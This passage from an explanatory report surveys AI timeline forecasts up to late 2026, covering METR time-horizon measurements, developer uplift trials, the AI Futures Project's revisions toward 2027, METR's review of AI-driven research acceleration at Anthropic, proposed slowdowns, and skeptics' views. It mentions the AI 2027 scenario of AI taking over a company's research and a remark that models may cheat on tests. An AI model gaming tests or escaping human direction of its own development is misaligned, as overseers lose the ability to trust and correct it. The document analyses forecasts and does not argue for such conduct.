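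The gap is larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' internal horizons with what METR's trend would predict for the same models, based on their scores on other benchmarks. The predictions were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam's figures put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about twelve minutes. Its 50% horizon would then be around fifteen times as long, compared with four to six times in METR's data. This suggests that length is a poor guide to which real tasks an AI can do.

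A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a date by about twenty months if both horizons doubled every four months. Naam thinks the delay is longer because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a growth rate, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, AI has to do these internal tasks to speed up AI research, so a forecaster who uses METR's unadjusted horizon will probably predict automation too early.

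In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

METR also tested directly how useful AI is by timing programmers with and without it. Between February and June 2025, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

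Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still believed that AI had shortened their work by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers whom the team had asked to predict the result had expected AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues had found a likely reason why a model with a one-hour time horizon could still slow developers down. On tasks from METR's own code, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer three to twelve minutes. The developers in the trial were maintainers, so a model with a one-hour horizon could reliably save them very little time, and they had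 to spend time writing prompts and checking the results.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

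The true benefit was probably larger, because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were presumably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who joined. In February 2026 it published the results, warned that they were unreliable, and said it would redesign the trial.

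Researchers can avoid this problem by letting everyone use AI but varying which model they get. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, with a result that a computer can measure, so it can't show how much faster a whole research project would go.

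## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from AI 2027 to November 2026

METR measures what AI can do, and others turn its measurements into forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has done this more openly than most. It moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates three times in 2026, and it published its reasons for every change.

Since December 2025 the group has mostly forecast two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI.

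| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

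The last change is larger than the difference between the dates, because the later forecast is for a harder milestone. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would be able to replace programmers by January 2030. Three months later, he expected AI to be able to replace researchers by the end of 2027.

### The scenario and its critic

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company whose AI takes over its coding, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors thought this was fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the story. They kept it in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander suggested reading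 the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, which leaves about a one in five chance that events move even faster.

The group also published a model to support the dates. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked thirty times faster and had thirty copies each. The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend in time horizons. With typical settings, it put the arrival in September 2028 if the horizon kept doubling at a steady pace, and in January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the one before.

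In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long examination of the model and objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. The forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve, because on an accelerating one the starting point hardly matters. If doublings begin at four months and each takes 10% less time than the last, an AI with a three-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one work year after 25 months, and an AI with a three-second horizon takes only 11 months longer. At a steady four months per doubling, starting from three seconds instead of three hours would add almost four years.

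Lifland and Kokotajlo took the critique seriously and discussed it with titotal, but kept the accelerating curve because the horizon must become infinite once AI outperforms people at tasks of every length. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun, and the forecast date depends on when it begins.

The scenario was also nearly finished before METR published its trend, so the model is better read as a statement of what the authors already believed than as the source of the date. Lifland didn't fully trust the model. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028.

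### Coding, research taste and feedback

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages but uses the same equations for all of them.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The model starts from the trend in METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder needs. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI already gives its developers, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

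Once AI can do a company's programming, people still have to decide what to program. The second stage covers what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding is of limited help at this stage because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait weeks for enough chips to run on. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it helps even when chips are scarce. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

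In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing people. Better AI has better taste, which speeds up the next improvement, but ideas also get harder to find. To compare the two effects, the model calculates how long each successive doubling of research speed would take if only the AI's taste improved. With Lifland's typical settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings get faster. Growing supplies of chips can also keep progress going when taste is not enough.

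### Five years later, mostly from corrections

With typical settings, the new model dated the superhuman coder to December 2031. That was a little over three years later than the old model's date with steady doublings, and almost five years later than its date with accelerating ones. The group broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI's help before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
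| New settings, mainly for how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the chips needed for experiments | 1 year |

New measurements explain little of this. The 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied, which added about 0.6 years. The group says its modeling changes mattered more than anything it had observed since April.

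Some of the changes corrected plain mistakes. The forecasters hadn't noticed that their old model treated software as never getting harder to improve, so that doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress forever. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could replace programmers. These errors support the more general complaint that the model's detail made it look more reliable than it was. They don't prove titotal right about the accelerating curve, which the new model kept.

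The choice of curve remained just as important, and could move the forecast by years without any new facts about what AI will do. Kokotajlo calculated that switching his version to steady doublings would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster pace seen since 2024 would bring it back to 2030.

Both forecasters then used their own judgment to adjust the model's results. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data. His 90% date was 2085. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, and he worried about relying so heavily on one trend. He kept the model's median but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

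### April 2026: a trend that didn't slow

In December, Kokotajlo thought progress would probably slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. By April there was no sign of a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

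The forecasts moved earlier mainly because both forecasters now estimated that time horizons were doubling faster. They had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. After adding Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models and switching to METR's larger task set, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Going from a one-hour horizon to a work year takes about eleven doublings, so in a simple extrapolation Kokotajlo's change alone shortens that period by about sixteen months.

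Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three work years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the new pace, this shortens his timeline by another six months. The new estimate may well be right, but it is much harder to check than the doubling time because it rests on his opinion about what a measurement means.

Evidence from outside METR's tests pointed the same way. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Some company researchers whom the AI Futures Project respected expected automated AI research even sooner than it did, though it gave their views little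 weight.

### August 2026: extrapolating uplift minus one

Forecasts based on time horizons had two weaknesses. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about the shape of the horizon growth curve. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, their preferred method, based on coding uplift.

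Uplift is how many times faster programmers work because of AI. If AI doesn't help at all, uplift is 1, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus one. The group assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals. Extrapolating uplift itself would be a mistake, since a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 looks like a gain of only 9%, though AI's contribution has doubled. If uplift today is *u* and the doubling time is *d*, then after a time *t*

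uplift = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here is how the date changes with the starting point and the pace:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift reaches 20 in |
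|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The forecast depends less on the finish line. Raising it from 20 to 32, the typical value in the full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where a plausible change in the target could move the date much more.

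Its main weakness is the data. The starting value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and 1.04 comes from the low end of METR's second trial with programmers, a trial that probably underestimated the benefit. The doubling time also rests on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies uplift doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually good model. METR (2026) had reviewed one such survey in May and found little evidence about risk in it, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

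Lifland and colleagues reply that a steady bias would not change the trend. If staff always report twice the true benefit, the reported benefit still doubles as often as the true one. But people may exaggerate more as their tools become more impressive, which would distort the trend. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's benefit, thinking it had made them faster when it had made them slower.

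The revenue method starts from the leading AI developer's annualized revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The group extended this relationship to the revenue it guessed an Automated Coder would bring in.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the settings for all three methods. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

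The three authors still disagreed widely about the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agree about the early dates. They disagree mostly about how long the milestone might take if it doesn't come soon.

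### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR had spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, chips, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

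METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public evidence for this is mostly one trend. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecasts, reports an increase from about 15 points a year to about 29. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

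Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation would cast doubt on the headline figure, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher there told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

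Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it withheld details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

There is some reason to think the hidden evidence supports the report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic estimated the speedup at just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to publish the more cautious version. But METR relied on Anthropic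 for the data and never tested the unreleased models itself.

### From twice as fast to 2027

The AI Futures Project responded within five days. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Cotra worked through the case of a full doubling. If training compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these also matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling it without extra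 chips takes nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimated that AI must be making researchers perhaps ten times as fast, though she considers this very uncertain.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported an average of 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji.

The group combined METR's estimate with other data in several ways to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

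| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

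All the authors concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The agreement among the five methods in the table is less impressive than it looks, because all of them depend on what Anthropic's models or staff are doing, and several directly use METR's estimate or the staff polls. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 turns out to have been unusually fast, most of the dates will be too early.

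### The four percent surprise

Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either METR's estimate is too high, the model was badly wrong, or something unlikely happened.

Someone who fully trusted the August model should have doubted METR's report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if the true figure were lower. If the chance that it is real starts at 4%, the report raises it to only 23%, because false reports would outnumber true ones by more than three to one. A starting chance of 20% would rise to 64%.

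The higher starting point seems more reasonable, because there was little reason to trust the 4%. Many of the model's settings were guesses, its predecessor had contained serious mistakes, and events in early 2026 had already moved faster than the group expected. A miss this large is better evidence of overconfidence in the model than of an error by METR. But an overall speed-up of 1.3 would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that, its share would be about 1.24, a much smaller surprise that would not justify such a large revision.

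The size of today's speed-up also determines how fast it seems to be growing. The group tried adding the assumption that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. As an illustration only, if that multiplier rose to 1.7 in six months, the gain over normal speed would grow from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would make progress nearly ten times as fast a year later. If the November figure were 1.24 instead, the doubling time would be almost two years. The difference between 1.24 and 1.7 is well within METR's range, but it determines whether the trend leads to an explosion in 2027 or a slight improvement.

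Another problem with the February 2027 date is that it comes from the same model that gave the speed-up such a low probability, using only the simulations that produced it. Those simulations tend to have other aggressive settings too. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If something the model leaves out caused the real speed-up, these simulations match it for the wrong reason and may exaggerate what happens next. Adding the assumption about May gives a later date because it implies that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly than it typically does in those simulations.

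The group said it had published quickly because of the urgency. It called its attempts to explain the model's failure highly preliminary and said there might be errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. The simpler extrapolations give some support to that view because they don't depend on the model, although one of them points to 2028.

### Objections to the November forecast

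Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in a published explainer, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he reconsidered what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly got much faster would want to give them more chips. In one model of AI research, doubling the chips for experiments would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no further help from AI.

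This is a strong objection to attributing the acceleration almost entirely to AI's labor, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic is moving faster. If the company moved chips to experiments because AI had made researchers more productive, AI is still partly responsible for the acceleration. The cause matters for the forecast because a company can't keep doubling the share of its chips used for experiments, whereas better AI could keep making researchers faster.

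Tadepalli also thinks the reported uplift is implausible. Making every researcher seven times faster is worth far more than hiring seven times as many, because people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in order. On the usual assumption, the speedup is equivalent to having about 49 times as many researchers. If the uplift were real, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, but Tadepalli suspects its researchers would disagree.

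OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times per researcher, and about 1.1 times for overall progress. This question seems better than asking people for a multiple, since it makes them consider what they would give up. But it leaves out the speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, which was already useful, so the true figure per researcher at OpenAI is probably higher than 1.3. Anthropic's may be different.

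Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much a forecast can depend on what staff mean by productivity. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed the fourfold figure from Anthropic's earlier survey. Anthropic had argued that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly a 40-fold productivity gain. Greenblatt thought that if people really did everything 40 times faster, progress would much more than double. Anthropic could have been right about its overall pace only if the fourfold figure meant something weaker than a fourfold speed-up of all research work.

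Evidence from other companies also favors a slower pace. Google DeepMind released models in the fall that brought it close to OpenAI and Anthropic again, which Tadepalli thinks would be surprising if Anthropic's internal AI were giving it a decisive advantage. Naam found that the tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate were more than a hundred times longer in the original *AI 2027* scenario than in OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own work. The scenario seriously overestimated what AI could do alone, though AI can speed up research a great deal while people still check and direct it.

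Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, and that people with long timelines often expect delays in other fields, for example because data is hard to collect. This objection applies to the 35% to 65% forecast for top-expert AI before 2028, but not to the forecast for AI research. Davidson also distinguishes between the two, and revised his view of an intelligence explosion less than his timeline for automating AI research.

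Mowshowitz accepts METR's report but gives the Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and he worries that some people have shifted their views too far, too fast. He also wonders why the report changed so many minds, since the companies had been saying similar things for months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, at least, had good reason to discount the companies' accounts of their own progress until another outsider had examined the data, even if the public still can't see most of it.

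### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. Before August, the group's documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention, while some of the authors assumed there would be none. The group then decided to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible.

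Such a forecast assumes no slowdown, so it isn't the overall chance that the event will happen. For example, if the Superhuman AI Researcher would have a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45%. If a slowdown happens and 2027 passes without the milestone, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because its assumption didn't hold.

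The slowdowns Anthropic has adopted so far are short. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the post was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the group's model, where a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the waits for successive models add up. It is still modest because researchers can keep using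 the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates are as uncertain as the model behind them. If researchers depend on having the newest AI model more than the group assumes, each wait would cause a longer delay. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Such a slowdown would change the forecast date far more than any of the group's revisions so far.

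## Why many forecasters still expect decades

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel when AGI would arrive, and the median expert said 2050. The panel gave its AGI forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic and about six months before the AI Futures Project settled on 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions about AI every month, as well as superforecasters who answer the same questions.

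### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute's strict definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one difficult occupation can delay it. If AI outperformed lawyers, accountants and engineers by 2032 but the best school counselors only in 2048, AGI would arrive in 2048. The definition also requires the AI to be on the market, so if a company automated its own research in 2027 but kept the system to itself, that system would not count as AGI.

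The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chances are lower:

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The superforecasters also said 80%, but their median was 2047. If their dates spread out in the same way, their overall chance passes 50% around 2054, compared with around 2057 for the experts.

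Both years are approximate, because the median of one answer and the median of another may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, one member gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median of 2035 if it comes, the second gives 80% and 2060, and the third gives 95% and 2050. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the real experts', though no member gave that pair. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in 2100 for the first member, some time after 2060 for the second, and soon after 2050 for the third. The middle forecast is therefore later than 2060, not 2057. With other answers, it could be earlier than the medians suggest.

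The question also asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

A similar question in the panel's first survey, in 2025, had a more serious problem. Respondents estimated what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of that scenario happening. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this mistake because respondents estimate the probability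 that a majority will agree.

### Higher expectations, but not of AGI

The panel has raised its estimate of how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10.

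| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The same people answered both times, so a change in respondents can't explain the increase. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% of all respondents rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Superforecasters moved the most, and their forecasts now look almost the same as the experts'.

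Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach at least level 9, the level of agriculture, by 2040, but the table of AGI dates implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other combines medians. It suggests, though, that some panelists expect AI to change the world enormously without passing the institute's test for AGI.

The strict definition explains only part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, because the panel also expected slower progress on METR's tasks. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert thought it would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected that by 2028. The experts' forecast implies 2.4 doublings in about four years, or one every 20 months, but the recent pace was closer to one every four months. Before the survey closed, an early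 version of Claude Mythos Preview had passed three hours. Benchmark results had also already outpaced most panelists' short-range forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Sarma and colleagues also found, more generally, that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. Some doubt that AI will soon be able to do the work. Others mostly accept that it will, but doubt that the economy will change quickly as a result.

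### Learning on the job

The best-known argument about capability is that current models don't learn from experience as an employee does. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then passing notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. A model can read notes about its earlier mistakes, but its parameters don't change between jobs.

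This would explain why models do well on exams and self-contained tasks but much worse in real jobs. It also suggests that a longer time horizon on clean tasks will not be enough, because much of a person's value after a year in a job comes from what they learned during that year.

Patel still believes this. In November, he said that AI was worse than people at almost everything (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). He said GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes, but could not be his video editor. He no longer expects the weakness to last long, though. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

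Patel changed his mind because AI research may not require the missing ability. Researchers can check many ideas automatically, for example by measuring whether a new training method lowers a model's loss on text it has not seen. If AI can find improvements this way, it may also find a better way for models to learn. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

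Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school contest problems. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in October 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need new theory, only methods that work better. This is a good reply, because most of the progress described in earlier forecasts came from trying fairly simple ideas at larger scale, and the maths results show that a system can be very productive without learning on the job.

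It is less clear that AI can choose what to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that turning a vague goal into a test that models can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggests tests such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, and notes that methods developed for one task often help with others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, for translation. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. If people have to keep inventing the tests, they will remain a bottleneck in the research that Patel expects AI to take over.

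Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also moved away from the longer view. In October 2025 he thought really useful agents might take ten years. According to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news article, by March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic. These changes make his 2025 remark a poor argument for long timelines, although people still quote it as one. They don't show when he expects AGI.

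### LeCun and Sutton on what language models lack

Yann LeCun has changed his view much less. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta and raised about $1 billion for a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. AMI is building "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. At a meeting in Seoul in October, LeCun said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

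LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The child understands falling, pushing and spilling far better than the model does, so LeCun concludes that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

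The calculation shows that there are large sources of data besides text, but it doesn't show that vision is necessary. Most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth understand the physical world well. AI developers can also train models on video. LeCun's argument is strongest for manual work, which the panel's definition of AGI leaves out.

In 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, LeCun says that AI mostly replays existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters for timelines because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so someone could accept his description and still expect current AI to automate the search for better AI. LeCun does not draw that conclusion and expects AI to advance gradually in many fields rather than jump suddenly.

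A researcher can also doubt language models without expecting AGI to take decades. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. One of the main obstacles to continual learning is that networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, but in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable". If he is right, what language models lack could arrive fairly soon.

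In a widely quoted March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 AI researchers said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). (Kokotajlo, the researcher in the headline, had already moved to much earlier dates.) The result is good evidence that most of these researchers thought AGI needed something new. The main problem with using the survey as a forecast is that it doesn't show how long they thought that would take to find. It also leaves open what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only six months old then, and a respondent who considered reinforcement learning a new approach could have doubted scaling and still expected AGI by 2030.

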